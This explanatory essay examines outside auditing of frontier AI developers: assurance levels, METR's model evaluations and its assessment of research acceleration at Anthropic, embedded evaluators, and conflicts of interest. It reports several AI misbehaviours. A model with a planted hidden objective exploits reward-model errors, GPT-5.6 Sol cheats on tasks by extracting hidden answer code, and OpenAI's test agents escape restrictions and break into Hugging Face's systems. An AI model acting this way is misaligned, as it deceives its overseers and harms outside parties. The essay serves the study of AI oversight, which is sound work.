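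The main defence of client-paid auditing is DeAngelo's argument that a large audit firm has too much income from its other clients to risk its good name for one of them. The firm should therefore refuse to approve false accounts whenever the expected loss is larger than the gain:

probability of exposure × future income lost > gain from pleasing the client

The argument holds only if someone is likely to expose a false report and clients want an auditor whom outsiders trust. Under Gujarat's ordinary system, auditors had little reason to fear exposure because hardly anyone checked their readings. Many plants also wanted only a pass, so a reputation for leniency could bring an auditor more business than a reputation for accuracy, as it can for a New York garage.

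Even in Gujarat, accuracy seems to have had some commercial value. Duflo and colleagues mention a separate analysis in which they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accurate reports charged higher prices. Some plants may have wanted a report the regulator would believe.

Reputation should work better in financial auditing, where a few large firms dominate and investors rely on their opinions. Duflo and colleagues accept this but argue that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without government oversight. Arthur Andersen's collapse supports both points, because the firm had a great deal to lose and lost it, but that risk had not kept it out of trouble.

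New rating companies might help expose poor audits in the carbon offset market. Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* quotes a defender of the market who says that much of it no longer relies on an auditor's yes or no, because ratings now grade each project's risk on a scale. If a project that an auditor had approved received a low rating, buyers would have reason to doubt the auditor as well as the project.

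But ratings can have the same weakness as audits if the seller pays for them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

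## What auditors of AI developers can detect

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because two teams could measure the smoke from the same chimney. An auditor of an AI developer has fewer measurements that a second team could check. Some of the developer's most important claims are about things nobody yet knows how to measure well, such as whether a model would try to escape the developer's control.

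### What there is to audit

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An auditor could examine several parts of their work:

- The models themselves. The auditor can test whether a model helps people plan cyberattacks, for example, or cheats on the tasks it receives.
- Training. Records of the data and rewards that shaped a model can help explain why it behaves as it does.
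- Security. The auditor can check how well the company protects a model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
- Internal use. Employees use new models before the public does, and those models may write code or run experiments on the company's own systems.
- Safety policy. Companies promise precautions for when their models reach certain capabilities. The auditor can check whether the models have reached them and whether the company kept its promise.

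*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by outsiders of what a developer claims about safety and security. The auditor also judges whether the company's systems and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. The definition therefore excludes most existing outside assessments, which use public information and products.

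They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because testing one model in isolation can lead to what they call an abstraction error, in which the auditor judges the whole company by one part of it. For example, a model might refuse every request for help with a cyberattack while its weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

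Because audits differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
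| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions on trust and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how much an auditor can examine and how much the auditor takes on trust. They don't measure accuracy, because an auditor with AAL-2 access can still misread the evidence, as the PwC auditors did when they missed the benzene.

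### A model with a planted fault

The closest thing to a measured accuracy rate for AI audits comes from an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a fault in a language model, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the fault was.

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents that described errors in this kind of scoring, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The resulting model had a hidden objective of giving answers that would score well, even when they were worse for the user.

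Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, analysing the model's internal workings and testing it with unusual prompts.

Three successes out of four give only a very rough estimate of the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99% even if the teams had been equivalent. The fourth team's failure suggests that access to weights and training data matters, but if access made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance that a single failure would be that team's.

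A real fault may be harder to find than this one. The researchers had put a description of the scoring errors into the training data, where a team could find it, but a harmful tendency that arises by accident might leave no such document. The teams also knew they were in an exercise, so they had a reason to keep searching after an ordinary explanation seemed to fit. The exercise did not include a model without a hidden objective, so it could not show how often auditors would report one that did not exist.

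### Testing a model before its release

Most outside assessments of real models have no planted answer to check their findings against. Many of the best documented come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and publishes its results.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR send prompts to the model and read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR planned to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

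The measurement therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and handled the cheating. Counting an answer obtained by cheating as a success would overstate the model's skill, but counting it as a failure might understate it, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. An evaluator who didn't notice the cheating would not know they had to choose how to score it.

METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, one of which was a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had followed its own policies, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, which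 concern how well a model's aims match those its developer intends. A reader who knows only that an outside body evaluated the model could easily assume that it had checked both.

More time would help auditors only if their tests still worked. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's evaluations of public models, that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

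### Checking an argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this argument and judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

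Anthropic's evidence included a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected to the small number of respondents, the framing of the survey and the coarse answer options. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of survey. It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer to one question as a "no".

METR also thought the argument had a gap. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated its research, but not the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do the work alone. A reviewer who checked only the figures in the report would have missed this omission.

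METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report. The review thus assessed whether the claim was true separately from how well the report supported it, a distinction that a pass or fail would have hidden.

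METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that the case relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

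METR then investigated the acceleration directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Over that period, that would be roughly 28 weeks of work for one person.

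The newsletter post thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what the team saw. It includes:

- test scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- measures of computing power and of how efficiently Anthropic used it
- numbers of employees, and which advances Anthropic credited to which staff
- surveys of how much employees thought AI had sped up their work
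- records of how much code staff and AI agents had written
- about 15 interviews with important staff.

The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data and helped analyse it. METR thought these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration.

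The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In simplified form:

acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year before then

A result of 2 means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the earlier rate. The result depends on which models and methods the calculation includes.

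| Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 1.4 and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 come from Bot Mutiny. It reports that METR thought the figure might be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

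Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. METR concluded only that progress on "well-specified tasks" had roughly doubled. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some METR staff disagreed or were uncertain.

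METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of about 2 times. The public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

### Why METR discounted the staff polls

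Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls and in interviews, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. A researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait for a week-long experiment to finish. METR had criticised Anthropic's February survey, and it was similarly sceptical of these polls even though they pointed towards its own conclusion.

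Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the figure of 12 could be about right. Her calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that a model's capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power is growing no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. She puts the increase at 2 to 3 times.

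Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives:

rate of improvement in methods = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

Making the left side 2 to 3 times larger without more computing power requires 4 to 9 times as much research work, because the work grows with the square of the increase. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

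Cotra's calculation assumes a doubling of overall progress, so it shows that a poll result of 12 is compatible with a doubling but does not confirm one. She calls the result very uncertain. If progress had accelerated by a factor of much less than 2, as some of METR's other calculations allow, the employees would have overestimated their gains considerably.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

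This disclosure is valuable because readers know what kind of information is missing. They can examine the trend in test scores, but not most of the reasoning about how much of the acceleration came from AI, or METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outside experts, who cannot see this evidence, might therefore have reached a different conclusion from it.

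Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for redacting a description of a new training method, but it is harder to judge whether it justifies all the redactions, because only Anthropic and METR know what they cover.

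Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The difference may be due to the subject. A company can describe how it supervises its AI agents without explaining how it builds better ones, but evidence about the speed of its research partly reveals how that research works.

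### A threshold at two

The figure of 2 matters because Anthropic had written it into its safety policy. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company reaches a threshold when capabilities are progressing, or are about to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

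In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with METR's account of the private version of the report and describes a less certain picture. Anthropic's private central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

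METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which a company should reach before the danger is high. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

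The pollution readings in Gujarat showed why figures just under a limit deserve a second look. Here, though, the company had shown the auditor its less certain private estimate, and the uncertainty was much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. The choice of baseline alone could determine whether the estimate reached 2. For example, if Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 20% higher than the average rate METR used (an invented figure), an acceleration of 1.9 would be only about 1.6 by the policy's definition.

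After reading METR's November assessment, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said that week, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An auditor can check a precise policy more easily than a vague promise, but precise wording doesn't help much when the measurement could be off by half.

Delays in publishing audits are also a problem. METR's review of the July models appeared nearly four months after the date it referred to, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the conditions under which those conclusions stop being valid.

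### How much METR could check for itself

METR's access and freedom to publish varied widely between assessments in 2026. The most limited assessment was its October review of how Anthropic's August report dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies entirely on the company's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight.

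| Assessment | What METR used | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Access to the model and its reasoning; OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of access; five tasks | Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off the final text |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's August report, October | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
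| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | Internal data, documents and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A reviewer who has only a report can find contradictions and weak inferences in it, but cannot detect a false statement consistent with the rest of the text. TÜV Rheinland had the same difficulty with PIP's paperwork. Questionnaires have a similar weakness, since an evaluator cannot check an answer about internal monitoring by prompting a model.

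Even in November, METR depended on figures that Anthropic had produced. METR's published summary of the data lists test scores and internal records, but no repeat measurements like the ones the engineering colleges made in Gujarat. Nothing suggests that the figures were false. METR also reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's public report had, so it is less likely to have simply adopted the company's view. But METR could not rule out significant deception, which Brundage and colleagues expect only of audits at their highest level.

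Judging by their descriptions, the November assessment and AAL-2 involve similar access to non-public information, but the assessment was narrower. METR investigated one question in depth and did not audit Anthropic's security or the full range of risks from its models.

### The skills and outlook of AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations form partnerships when they lack some of it. The necessary skills are so varied that few individuals would be good at all of them. METR's staff, for example, had to recognise when GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, criticise the design of a survey, and decide whether data on training supported a particular explanation for faster progress. A security audit would need people who can break into computer systems, and a check on internal decisions would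 need people who can read governance records and interview managers.

Knowledge of the industry, in the sense used for factory auditors, is especially hard to obtain when auditing AI developers, because much of what is normal in AI training is secret and changes quickly. During the November assessment, METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An auditor who had stopped earlier would have reported one of the earlier views.

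Evaluators' assumptions also influence which risks they examine. METR's assessments focus on whether AI could speed up AI research and whether models could escape human control. A parent could not learn from a clean result on those questions whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, nor could a bank learn whether a developer can keep its data safe. Brundage and colleagues include both of these harms in their four categories. If several evaluators with the same concerns examined a company, it could appear thoroughly audited even if nobody had checked for other risks.

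Auditors' prior expectations can also affect what they detect. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Someone with that expectation might stop at the first ordinary explanation, such as a burst of hiring. METR's staff kept investigating and changed their minds, so the evidence seems to have outweighed their expectation. But an evaluator who expects dramatic acceleration could accept weak evidence for it, such as the Slack polls.

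### Whether it is too early to verify

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet verify AI companies' most important safety claims. She argues that companies do not make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from tests of their models' aims, but training may have taught the models to do well on the tests without changing how they behave elsewhere.

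Cotra sees verification as a worthwhile goal but thinks much more evidence is needed first. She thinks outside investigators should work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about a risk and devise ways to test them. They should also publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers do not have to trust their judgment on difficult questions. She expects that competing companies could then learn from one another's safety work, and that independent scientists, who do not profit from faster development, could help set standards. Outsiders could also tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

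Eight months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had argued against relying on transparency. They argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. They also accept that some methods are missing, so they describe AAL-3 and AAL-4 as research goals and recommend starting with what auditors can do now.

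Cotra's argument is strongest for claims about future loss of control. METR staff who saw the same data at Anthropic did not fully agree even on a simpler question, how much faster research had become. ISO expects separate auditors to reach similar conclusions, but the methods that would make this likely do not yet exist for AI risk.

Her argument is weaker for claims that auditors can verify without new science. METR discovered that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer without needing a theory of AI risk. An auditor can also check whether a company restricts access to its models' weights, or whether it ran the tests its policy requires. Auditors can begin this work while researchers study the harder questions, provided nobody presents it as evidence that a model is safe.

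The advocates of auditing also propose a partial solution to the problem of redaction, in which the public receives a summary or redacted report while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. A regulator with its own experts could then check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the road map that McCandlish feared. Independent scientists would still see only the redacted version, so the proposal would not provide the wider scrutiny that Cotra wants.

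## Ties between AI developers and their evaluators

Outside evaluators can examine an AI company's internal work only if the company lets them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through its training and ask the engineers what went wrong. But the evaluator also sees those engineers every day and needs the company's permission to stay.

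Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted them to report incidents, verify that companies follow their own safety practices, and help assess both the training and the finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

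On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company works with evaluators because it can't publish safety information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It shows this information to the evaluators, who share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work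 on alignment. This should help the evaluators find problems, since an engineer is more likely to mention a failed test to a colleague than to an inspector. It may also lead the evaluators to start to identify with Anthropic's staff and think of both groups as "we".

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
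| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named in October |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

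METR's other reviews that autumn had weaker terms. Jurkovic and colleagues began their October review before the announcement. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept their conclusions. The November assessment of Anthropic's research speed was also separate from the embedded team's work, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reprinted. The heavy redactions in that assessment therefore don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower rights over the embedded team's reports.

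SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. The company told Reuters that it approves reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work, which is a sensible way to catch technical mistakes. But Anthropic will read SecureBio's review before deciding whether to expand its access and freedom to publish, so SecureBio has a reason to please the company, much like an accountant who hopes to be reappointed.

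### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, two months after Altman's promise, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for what it calls a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will have "deep access" to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased models. The terms below come mainly from statements by OpenAI and the assessors, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

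| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
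| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they give far less than employee-level access. They are brief, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's broader pledge. OpenAI may still expand the pilots. For example, it plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with wider access.

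UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has selected, although Apollo can suggest names. Sedex, by contrast, tells factory auditors to choose the interviewees themselves.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, but the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. The rule should reduce false alarms by preventing Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also keeps problems that only employees know about out of Apollo's reports. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)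 calls such disclosures "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as essential to the pilot.

### Friends, former colleagues and a shared workplace

Some ties between evaluators and developers predate all of these agreements. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, quotes a METR report disclosing that some METR staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem, and that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

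The disclosure doesn't give the number of staff with such ties, and it predates the embedded team, so it can't show whether any of the six have friends at Anthropic. It also doesn't include what the friends do there. An evaluator who shares a flat with someone in Anthropic's sales department has a weaker conflict than one who is close to the designer of the safeguards under review. Some friends may also be safety researchers who want the company's problems exposed and would tell a friend about them sooner than a stranger.

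These ties exist partly because of the skills the work requires. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. People who have trained frontier models know where training goes wrong, and most of them learned this at a small number of companies. METR has already struggled to hire enough researchers. A rule against hiring anyone with friends or former colleagues at a developer would make its staff more independent, but it would exclude many of the people best able to recognise a problem.

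METR says on its website that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. Disclosure warns readers but doesn't remove the conflict. The Chinese study of auditors and executives from the same university found worse results for connected pairs even though anyone could have looked up where they studied.

### Money and other business

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small amount comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models.

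Gyges objects that these tokens are worth millions of dollars, so METR is not financially independent. The objection has some merit, because METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which would suffer if a company withdrew them. Paying for the tokens would remove the gift, but an evaluator would still need the company's permission to use an unreleased model.

Gyges also describes an indirect link between METR and people who profit from Anthropic's growth. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie. But METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND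 Corporation, a research institute. He suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR but says he can't prove it. For comparison, CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in new commitments, raised over six months.

Accenture has much more direct ties to Anthropic. The consulting company was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic itself pays for it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

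A harsh report on Anthropic could therefore damage a business that Accenture shares with it. Under the independence criteria in Anthropic's October announcement, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting company with many other clients might meet these criteria, since it could survive losing one partner. But the Phar-Mor case suggests that an evaluator can have a strong reason to please a client without depending on it for survival.

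More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter from evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The signatories also want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

Under a rule like that, Accenture could not evaluate Anthropic while the two were partners, which would exclude one of the few evaluators with enough staff to examine a whole company. In September, Anthropic said that it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent and had no settled source of funding. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, much like the central fund in Gujarat. Pooled funding would end Anthropic's payments for the evaluation, but Accenture would still profit from their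 joint business.

Apollo Research and METR take different views on payment. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, because unpaid work limits evaluation to organisations that can attract donors, who may have their own interests. The more accurate auditors in Gujarat were also paid a fee, though not by the plants.

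Goodfire's position is unusual because its client, OpenAI, reportedly wanted to buy it. Thezvi cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible sale could make an evaluator's owners reluctant to offend the buyer, but Goodfire's owners may have little need for OpenAI's approval, since they just turned down a sale.

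### Who controls the text

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. In private negotiations, however, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted, and a week later the company announced that METR had the right to publish without its approval.

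Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that requires an evaluator to get the developer's consent before publishing confidential information. Such contracts are common in the technology industry, but they are a bigger problem for evaluators because their evidence about a model's risk can be the same information that the company regards as a trade secret.

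The companies feared that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. One of the two precautions the negotiators discussed was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. This could prevent leaks, but engineers would be less willing to describe problems in front of an observer. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, much as factory auditors interview workers without their managers present.

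*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators lack privacy from the company they assess. If a company can see which tests an evaluator is preparing, for example, it could train its model to pass them. METR's team at Anthropic works on the company's hardware, so its privacy depends partly on what Anthropic records and who can read it.

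The other precaution was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but evaluators would lose the chance to compare companies. Some resident nuclear inspectors get a similar chance by spending a week each year at another site.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how wanting to keep access can affect a report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days examining OpenAI's records but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

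METR and Redwood then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. According to Reuters, they said that apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

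METR and Redwood's admission to readers is more informative than a list of friendships because it describes an effect on a real report. They were trying to protect future investigations, not necessarily acting out of affection for OpenAI. The New York Fed's examiners had a similar motive when they worried that hard questions would make Goldman Sachs less forthcoming. Still, readers can't compare the published version with the one METR and Redwood would have written without considering other developers' reactions.

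### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

OpenAI said the three researchers had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reprints a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said an internal investigation had found misconduct beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The leaders denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

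The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

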